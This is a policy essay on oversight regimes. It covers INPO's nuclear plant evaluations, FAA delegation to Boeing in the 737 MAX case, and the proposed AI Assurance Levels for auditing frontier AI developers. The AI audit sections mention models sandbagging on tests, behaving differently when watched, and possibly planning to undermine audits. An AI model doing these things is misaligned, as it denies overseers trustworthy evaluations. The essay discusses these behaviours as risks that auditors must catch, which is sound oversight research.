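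Some weeks after the visit, INPO presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an "exit meeting". It also gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and sends a team back to plants with low grades to check on progress. All the members attend INPO's annual conference for chief executives, according to slides from CSIS, and INPO has used these meetings to show the executives how their plants compare. Being ranked last in front of peers is harder for an executive to ignore than a critical letter.

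INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that all the stations INPO is responsible for had begun reporting the same data about three years earlier, so INPO can compare them directly. INPO sorts stations into four categories by how much attention they need, and just under 70% are in the category that needs the least.

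The board that oversees INPO consists of utility chief executives. Place told Gallier that these executives expect INPO to be demanding, but INPO also grades their plants.

### Who reads the evaluations

The full evaluation goes to the utility and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities set up. NEIL covers damage to the utilities' plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a plant shuts down. It can charge a badly run plant more or refuse to insure it, and Devanney thinks that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. However, GAO found that the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive the evaluations.

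The NRC keeps resident inspectors at each plant. Since August 1990 they have had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant, record that they did, and check that the utility has told the NRC about any serious safety problem the evaluation describes. But they may not take the evaluation away, copy it or use it as the basis for regulatory action. If an evaluation raises an urgent safety question, they can ask the utility what it has done about the problem, and the NRC can investigate for itself.

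These rules are meant to keep the two bodies independent. INPO also told GAO that wider distribution would make plant staff less candid, and that utilities that worried about their reputations would aim to meet only the legal minimum.

NRC staff told GAO that their inspectors usually knew about significant problems before INPO reported them, and could not name a case in which an INPO evaluation had led to follow-up. But the campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas INPO covered, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The NRC can be expected to leave some issues unaddressed when INPO's standards are higher than its own, but omissions in every area are hard to reconcile with what the staff told GAO.

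In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had earlier cut back its reviews of plant management because INPO was doing similar work. Special NRC teams examined how ten plants were managed in 1981, but only three to six a year from 1982. The teams had also judged how well INPO did its job, so the cut reduced the NRC's checks on INPO as the NRC began to depend on it more.

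The NRC also held back about 12 public safety notices over two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania are unusually well documented. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described them in a letter to the directors of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

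In December 1984 INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to correct poor work. After the next evaluation, in December 1985, INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*, the evaluators had recorded 431 shortfalls and caught some junior operators reading unauthorized material on duty. The company's executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate wrote again. In October 1986 INPO raised the grade to 4.

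According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down a week later. INPO had criticized the operators' conduct and supervision but had not discovered the sleeping. The whistleblowers were General Electric engineers the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first told the company's managers, without success.

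The shutdown did not immediately change the managers' attitude. In September 1987 INPO evaluated the plant again and put it back in the lowest category. At the exit meeting, the chief executive asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company refused to let INPO see the files from its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted. Witnesses had described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and rubber-band fights between licensed operators.

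Pate's letter of January 1988 told the directors that the trouble came from head office, and that the company had punished plant staff but nobody at headquarters. He asked that NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC's leaders also see the letter. Austin said it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned on 3 February, after the letter became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

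The NRC later proposed fining the company a record $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The agency allowed the plant to restart in 1989, after the company changed its management.

INPO diagnosed the problem correctly more than two years before the shutdown, which is much better than Andersen did at Enron. But its warnings did not get the company to change. Pate's chronology records no action by NEIL, although NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive every evaluation. Disapproval from other utilities' executives had no visible effect. The company changed its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant and Pate had taken his criticism to the board and the regulator.

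### Davis-Besse

In July and August 1984, one of the NRC's special teams inspected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, looking mainly at how managers controlled the work. Equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators. According to GAO, the NRC concluded that reviewing management was not enough. The NRC replaced these inspections with ones that follow a single safety system from design through testing, then examine management to find out why any faults occurred.

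In March 2002, workers discovered a far more dangerous problem at the Davis-Besse reactor. Over years, leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in its steel lid, and only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC had wanted the plant to inspect by the end of 2001 for the kind of cracks that caused the leak, but had let it keep running until February 2002.

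INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades by then, and its visits to Davis-Besse did not prevent the corrosion. Because INPO does not publish its evaluations, the public cannot readily check whether the evaluators overlooked the corrosion or reported signs of it to managers who did nothing. An oversight by the evaluators would call for better inspectors, while inaction by managers would call for a regulator who acts on what inspectors find.

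An AI auditor could repeat the NRC's 1984 mistake if it read a developer's safety procedures and interviewed its managers without testing whether a particular safeguard works. Choosing a few safeguards and following each one from the written policy to the running model would be safer.

### Can the public obtain the reports?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A privacy group used the Act to obtain a redacted assessment of Facebook. The Act is probably also one reason the NRC's inspectors may not take copies of INPO's evaluations, since the NRC cannot release a document it doesn't have.

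The NRC did hold other INPO reports, which analysed accidents and equipment failures so that plants could learn from one another. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, asked for these reports. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

Under a 1974 test, such information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain similar information, or would substantially harm the provider's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit voted 7–4 to keep this test only for information that companies are required to submit. It held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO kept its reports private and gave them to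 the NRC voluntarily, so the NRC won the case.

Critical Mass warned that agencies and companies could exploit the distinction. It alleged that the NRC had planned to make utilities report much more but dropped the plan when INPO offered a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on this court, dissented. She pointed out that the NRC admitted it could have compelled the utilities to provide the information, and that the reports would help citizens judge the NRC's performance. She argued that under the new rule, no court would check whether the secrecy was reasonable.

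The Supreme Court made secrecy easier still in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had asked how much each shop received in food stamps. The justices ruled 6–3 that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* told agencies to stop applying the competitive-harm test. The ruling also ended the distinction between voluntary and required reports on which *Critical Mass* was decided. Several courts have since held that the government's assurance isn't necessary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required* (2021).

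Agencies still have to show that the information is commercial. An earlier ruling in the *Critical Mass* case found that INPO's safety reports were commercial, partly because releasing them could affect the utilities' business. But in 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences alone are not enough, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. Details of a developer's training methods would surely qualify, but a plain description of how a model misbehaved might be harder to defend as commercial.

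Even so, a federal agency could probably keep most of an AI audit secret, including one that the law forced the developer to submit. Developers therefore have less reason to demand special secrecy rules before they cooperate, and citizens can't count on freedom-of-information requests to learn what auditors found. If lawmakers want the public to see a summary, they should require one. An agency can also announce beforehand which parts it will publish. Under the Department of Justice's guidance, a company that submits information after such a notice cannot claim that those parts are confidential.

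### Would AI developers police one another?

INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities partly because most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing if an engineer from Ohio copied its maintenance schedule. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a developer would lose a great deal if a rival's engineer learned how it trains its models.

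INPO already faces a version of this problem with companies that design new kinds of reactor. Place told Gallier that these companies compete for investors and guard their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some that will not talk without them. INPO argues that they should still share their experience of building and running plants, because a serious accident at any plant would harm the whole industry.

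There is a good case that this is true of AI as well. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and decided to phase out the rest, although the reactors' owners had nothing to do with the accident. If one developer's model helped someone start an epidemic, governments might restrict every company's most capable models, and frightened customers might not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Courts and insurers would also ask the companies similar questions.

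But a developer could gain from a rival's smaller accident by winning its customers. It also bears the full cost of delaying a launch to make a model safer, while its competitors share the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Utilities have a stronger incentive to watch one another because they share the cost of accidents through Price-Anderson and their mutual insurer, NEIL. Lawmakers could create a similar incentive by making AI developers share liability for very large losses and giving their insurer the audit reports. With only half a dozen developers, however, a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all. The insurer would also have to cover harm to the public, which NEIL does not, or it would have little reason to try to prevent that harm.

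After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the presidential commission looked to INPO as a model and recommended that the oil industry police itself. Oil companies compete more directly than utilities do. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog, described it as an open question whether oil executives would respond as the utilities had. The industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, promised a safety programme with independent, third-party auditors. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said that any new body should be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

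For the same reason, independent auditors would suit AI better than visiting teams from rival developers. Developers could still copy INPO's system for sharing lessons from accidents and near misses. For example, a warning that a certain kind of test environment lets models reach the internet could help every developer without revealing how any of them trains its models.

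## Boeing: company employees who certify for the regulator

Many of the people who decide whether a new American airliner meets the government's safety rules work for its manufacturer, whereas INPO's evaluators do not work for the plant they grade. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American-made aircraft before its sale and use in the United States, and Congress lets the agency delegate much of this work to qualified people outside the government, who act as the FAA's legal representatives. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role at the time of the 737 MAX, a model that had two crashes within five months, killing 346 people.

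### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules, and a delegate decides on the FAA's behalf whether it does. For example, one group of Boeing engineers might submit test results for a new brake, and a delegate elsewhere in the company would decide whether the brake meets the standard. The FAA is supposed to review the delegates' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it approves the aircraft. The agency has relied on delegates for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries use them too.

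The FAA used to appoint many delegates individually, including some independent consultants. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company, and a unit of the company's staff does the FAA's work. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an inspector general's finding that the change significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving individual delegates. Boeing therefore gained more say over who judged its designs, while it continued to pay and supervise those people.

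ODA was meant for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that the FAA's own engineers could focus on new and safety-critical ones. In practice, delegation went much further, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

### What the FAA was not told about the 737 MAX

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. These included the plans for the flight controls and the stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Those plans covered new software called MCAS, which later played a critical role in both 737 MAX crashes.

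Boeing needed MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and positioned differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. The software moved the stabilizer to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly.

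MCAS was the kind of new, safety-critical feature that the FAA was supposed to examine itself. The agency at first reserved the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but later passed them to Boeing's delegates. Boeing had also played down the importance of MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to describe it as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

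In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The House Transportation Committee documented four cases in which delegates kept quiet about something the FAA would have wanted to know.

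| What Boeing knew | What the delegates did |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Four delegates knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| In 2013 employees planned to play down the newness of MCAS | A delegate agreed with the plan, and apparently did not tell the FAA |
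| In 2016 a delegate worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate raised this inside Boeing, which did not deal with it properly, but not with the FAA |
| In 2017 and 2018 Boeing delivered aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between sensors did not work | A delegate who knew took no action to inform the FAA |

The rules allowed Boeing to withhold some of this information. It did not have to share the simulator result, for instance, even though federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the MAX. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed the procedures could have passed the company.

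The Boeing case also offers a good argument for using insiders. In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, three years before such a failure contributed to a crash. An outside auditor visiting for a few weeks might never have thought to ask. But Boeing's procedures made it hard for delegates to raise concerns with the government. According to a review by American and foreign aviation authorities, delegates could contact the FAA office that oversaw Boeing only with technical questions about an approved way of showing compliance.

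### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

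Investigators also found problems with Lion Air's maintenance records, so Boeing was not the only company at fault. The House Transportation Committee thinks that FAA specialists would probably have recognized the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. This is plausible, but the specialists would still have needed their managers' support. In other cases, including one about lightning protection on the Boeing 787, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts.

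### Pressure on the delegates and on the FAA

In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the MAX, it surveyed its delegates. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The results suggest that many delegates doubted whether the company wanted them to act independently, though they do not show that pressure changed any particular safety finding.

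Replacing every delegate with a government official would not have guaranteed independence, because government employees felt pressure too. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49% thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

The FAA also had too few people to supervise the delegates. Its Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 delegates. Only six of the engineers were senior. The inspector general had warned in 2015 that FAA oversight of such programmes often found minor paperwork errors rather than serious safety problems. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing the agency's staff objected to plans to cut engineers' involvement further. They wrote that expecting a company with a large financial stake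 to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature".

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Three of its provisions deal directly with delegates:

- A company still nominates its delegates, but the FAA must approve each new one.
- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers may not interfere with a delegate's work, for example through threats or by assigning conflicting duties. The FAA can fine those who do.
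- Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid delegates and FAA staff to talk to each other.

The Act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how those systems can fail. This requirement matters because a delegate who is free to call the FAA may not think to do so.

The next February, the inspector general reported that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure that delegates were independent enough. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, responded by pressing the FAA to carry out the Act "without delay" (House Transportation Committee, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026. One of those two would update the rules for new versions of old aircraft. Boeing had certified the MAX as a variant of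 a 1967 design, which encouraged its engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition.

An expert panel set up under the Act found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit in a way that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against delegates through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The FAA meanwhile took back some certification work. When it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, its own staff judged whether the design changes complied with the rules, according to HSToday. Even then, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests that the FAA ran itself to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to Senate Commerce Committee investigators.

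### The door plug, and Boeing's return to certifying

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Nobody died. Unlike the crashes, this accident was caused by a fault in how Boeing had built the aircraft, not in its design.

It also showed that government certification can miss defects. Since 2019 the FAA had barred Boeing from issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates, the last check that a finished aircraft is safe, and FAA inspectors had issued them instead. But an inspector looking at a finished aircraft would have struggled to see that bolts were missing behind a panel.

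The FAA capped production of the MAX and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage. It found multiple cases where the companies allegedly failed to follow quality-control requirements. It later sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the door-plug accident, according to Fortune (2025). The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a MAX that the delegate thought did not comply, so Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had tried to stop this kind of pressure three years earlier.

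The FAA had nearly given Boeing its authority back before the accident. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the inspector general criticized the August 2023 attempt because the FAA had no objective criteria. For the 787, the FAA had relied on only three inspections.

The FAA was more careful the next time it delegated certification to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's delegates taking alternate weeks. After eight months the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups, and on 20 July 2026 it restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to FAA (2026).

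Alternating weeks with Boeing's delegates let the FAA compare its results with theirs, which it could not do in 2023. But the two groups checked different aircraft, and the delegates presumably knew that the FAA would compare the results. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures. The back-checks in Gujarat were a stricter test, because a second team measured the same chimney soon after the first. The FAA could do something similar by re-inspecting a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's delegates pass. It plans to keep auditing Boeing's production, and argues that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in manufacturing. That is sensible, because inspectors are more likely to notice a missing bolt while the aircraft is being assembled.

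### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all this work itself. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing. Even if Congress paid for thousands more officials, Boeing's engineers would still know more about the aircraft they had designed.

Defenders also point to the safety record. In August 2018 the FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, in a system with more than 10 million flights a year. This record shows that delegation was compatible with very safe flying, but not that it made flying safer, since many other things affect safety and part of the improvement came before ODA. The figures also leave out the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, because those airlines were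 foreign.

The aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX wanted the FAA to be more directly involved in the safety-critical parts of certification, but they did not conclude that it should stop delegating.

### Two tests for people inside an AI developer

A government overseeing frontier AI would also depend on people working inside the companies, whether the developer's own safety staff or outside evaluators. Boeing's history suggests two tests of whether this arrangement can work.

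These people need a named official they can call without the company's permission, and protection against losing their job, pay or access for doing so. For an outside evaluator, much of this depends on the contract with the developer. They should also have to report certain facts, as British bank auditors do, because several of Boeing's delegates kept quiet without breaking any rule. Those facts should include any major change to a model or its safeguards since officials last reviewed it. Otherwise a developer could get approval from officials who had an earlier version in mind, as Boeing did with MCAS.

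If AI officials delegate all the practical work, they will probably struggle to check the answers they get from the people doing it, as the FTC's staff did with PwC's answers about Facebook. The authorities that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX warned that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the plane because they had been too little involved. An AI agency's own staff should therefore decide which features of a model are new enough that the government should test them directly.

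## What an auditor of a frontier AI developer would check

Boeing's delegates certified aircraft against detailed federal design rules, but an auditor of a frontier AI developer has no comparable rules and must first decide which parts of the company to examine. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed answer so far. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers. AVERI plans some pilot audits, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it does not intend to become a regular auditor.

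### Four kinds of risk and three parts of the company

The proposal asks auditors to look at four kinds of risk:

- Misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting files that its user needed.
- Failures of information security, such as a thief copying customers' data or the model itself.
- Emergent social harm, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot, or a chatbot making it easier for someone to hurt themselves.

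Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. This is decent evidence that the list covers past problems, but it can't show whether it covers disasters that haven't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

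To judge these risks, the auditor would examine the company's models and systems, including the filters that block dangerous requests and the checks on who can log in. The auditor would also examine how many computing chips the company has, how well it protects them and what it uses them for. A training run occupies thousands of chips even if the company never announces it. If a developer can't account for its chips, either its managers don't know what their staff are doing or someone is hiding how the chips are used.

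Last, the auditor would check governance, meaning who decides whether to release a model, how the company responds to incidents, and whether its staff cut corners. These findings help the auditor decide how far to trust everything else. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on launching the model that month.

### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can reach a true conclusion about one part of a company and still leave readers with a false impression of the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

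Developers keep many versions of their models at once, and the public one is the easiest to audit but may also be the best behaved. An auditor could test a developer's public chatbot and correctly find that it refuses to write malware, while the developer's researchers use another version that doesn't refuse and can run code on the company's own servers.

The developer may also change the system after the audit. In March, an auditor might find that a chatbot poses little risk of fraud because it can't send emails. If the developer connects it to users' email accounts in June, the finding no longer applies, even though the model is the same. Looser filters or different instructions can have a similar effect.

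Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer ten innocent-looking questions in separate chats, and another program could assemble the answers into a plan. An auditor who graded each chat on its own would pass all ten. An auditor could also overestimate risk by looking only at a model's abilities, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

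Finally, an auditor would check how well the developer protects its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The weights are the crucial asset because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer could have excellent passwords and monitoring on its public product while its engineers keep a copy of the weights on a poorly protected research server. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

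One proposal is for auditors to judge the company as a whole. A narrower audit can still be useful if the auditor says plainly what it left out. Otherwise customers and officials will probably take a finding that one chatbot is well controlled to mean that the whole company is safe.

### Four levels of assurance

A small team with three weeks and little more than a customer's access can't rule out all of these errors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor could have found. The table gives their readiness estimates from January 2026.

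| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; sees a few internal documents | Runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities; makes limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews key staff | Possible now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Sees some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and past decisions | Repeats some of the developer's tests; checks that customers get the model it tested; compares decisions with written policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
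| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Sees all models in full, and may examine any system, process or decision | Monitors models and computing use continuously; reviews major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Has logs that reveal tampering, and can inspect sites at short notice; several independent teams have full access | Checks chips for tampering; makes surprise inspections; pays whistleblowers; tries to fool its own monitoring | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

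The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the developer. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, so it can catch sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't lying and that the areas it didn't sample resemble the ones it did.

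An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including any large secret training run. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat at every opportunity. The paper compares AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty and suggests that the United States and China might need it if they agreed on common safety rules.

A high level does not mean that the developer is safe. An AAL-3 auditor might be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

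By one very uncertain estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Britain's skilled person reviews commonly cost similar amounts. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a leading developer, though it might be for a start-up.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. AAL-1 is a modest target, since Fortune (2026) likens it to the outside testing that developers already commission. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

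### What has changed since January 2026

The proposed date for AAL-2 has passed. It was conditional on standard methods and better ways to protect developers' secrets. At the end of September, evaluators said there were still no standards for how they work with developers or what they report, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Some evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and asks evaluators to disclose how they worked. One disclosure came from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days is shorter than a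 usual AAL-1 audit and much shorter than the months AAL-2 requires. Such a tight schedule doesn't seem unusual, since Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

There has been more progress on access. In September, Anthropic announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as one way to monitor a developer continuously.

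Models have meanwhile become harder to test. In January the authors thought it would be at least a few months before an AI system could make sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. By September Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, was warning that models notice so much about their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them unobserved. Auditors can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, though this doesn't mean that any model has tried to defeat an audit.

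The technology for AAL-4 is also unfinished. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) still lists verification technology among the things the US government should help develop. Taylor (2026), who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can check is widening. Early 2027 seems optimistic for AAL-3, because evaluators still struggle to get more than a week or two with a new model.

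### One audit from claim to opinion

Suppose a developer claims that "every model was tested for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment". Internal deployment begins when the company's staff, or AI agents working for them, start to use the model. The claim matters because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor first defines the terms, including whether a slightly retrained version of an old model counts as a model and whether a trial by five engineers counts as deployment. If the auditor leaves these questions until later, the developer can choose definitions that exclude any awkward case. Suppose they agree to count every version that anyone outside its training team used during a given 100-day period. The developer then hands over a list of 1,000 versions, with the date each was first used.

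Next the auditor checks whether the list is complete, using records that the people who wrote the list don't control. If the developer has 100,000 AI chips, it had 240 million chip-hours available in 100 days. The auditor compares this total with the logs of what the chips were doing:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the versions on the list | 150 million |
| Running models for customers and staff | 60 million |
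| Idle or under repair | 22 million |
| Unexplained | 8 million |
| Total | 240 million |

The unexplained 8 million chip-hours are only about 3% of the total, but if retraining an existing model into a new version takes 100,000 chip-hours, they are enough for 80 versions that aren't on the list. The auditor has to trace those hours or disclose the gap in its opinion.

Computing records won't show every dangerous change, because some use almost no computing. An engineer can switch off a safety filter in seconds, or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. So the auditor should also compare the models that staff and agents used with the list. This would catch a version that took little computing to make but that people relied on every day.

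The auditor can now take a sample. It draws 59 versions at random from the list, without letting the developer choose any of them. For each one, it looks for a test report on exactly that version, dated before anyone outside the training team used it. Suppose it finds no exceptions. If 5% of the versions on the list had gone untested, each draw would have had a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance of 59 clean draws in a row would have been

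0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

If the true exception rate were 5% or higher, the auditor would have been very unlikely to find no exceptions. It can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

That is weaker than the developer's claim that every version was tested, since a rate just below 5% would still mean almost 50 untested versions. By the same formula, the auditor would need 299 clean cases to bring the limit down to 1%. If it found one exception among the 59, the claim would be false, and the limit would rise to nearly 8%. It also matters which versions went untested, since one powerful model could be more dangerous than 40 small variants of an old one. The auditor should therefore check all of the most capable models and sample only the rest.

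The auditor draws the sample from the list, so checking it can't reveal models missing from the list, and neither can checking all 1,000 versions. Only comparing the list with computing and usage records can reveal a missing model, so that comparison has to come first.

The sample also does not show whether the tests were good, since all 59 reports might rest on the same ten easy questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes two ways to check a test's quality. An assessor can repeat the test, which sometimes exposes scoring errors or shows that the result depends on small changes in wording. The assessor can also examine the test's design, because a quiz about germs, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues would also have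 the auditor look for signs of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

After these checks, an AAL-2 auditor could state that it found no untested version among the most capable models or in a random sample of the others, but not that every model was tested. It would give the sample size and the share of computing it couldn't explain, list the tests it repeated, and say that it had assumed the logs were genuine. If the developer had refused to hand over its usage logs, the auditor would have to say that it couldn't judge whether the list was complete.

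### Who gets the report, and who checks and pays the auditor

Boards, and sometimes regulators, would read the full report, and outsiders would see a summary. In the full report, the auditor would state what it didn't examine and why, including anything the developer refused to show. It would also give its level of assurance, its reasoning and its recommended fixes.

The developer could correct mistakes in a draft of the auditor's report, but the auditor would record the developer's objections and include them in the final version where appropriate. New York has a similar rule for bank consultants.

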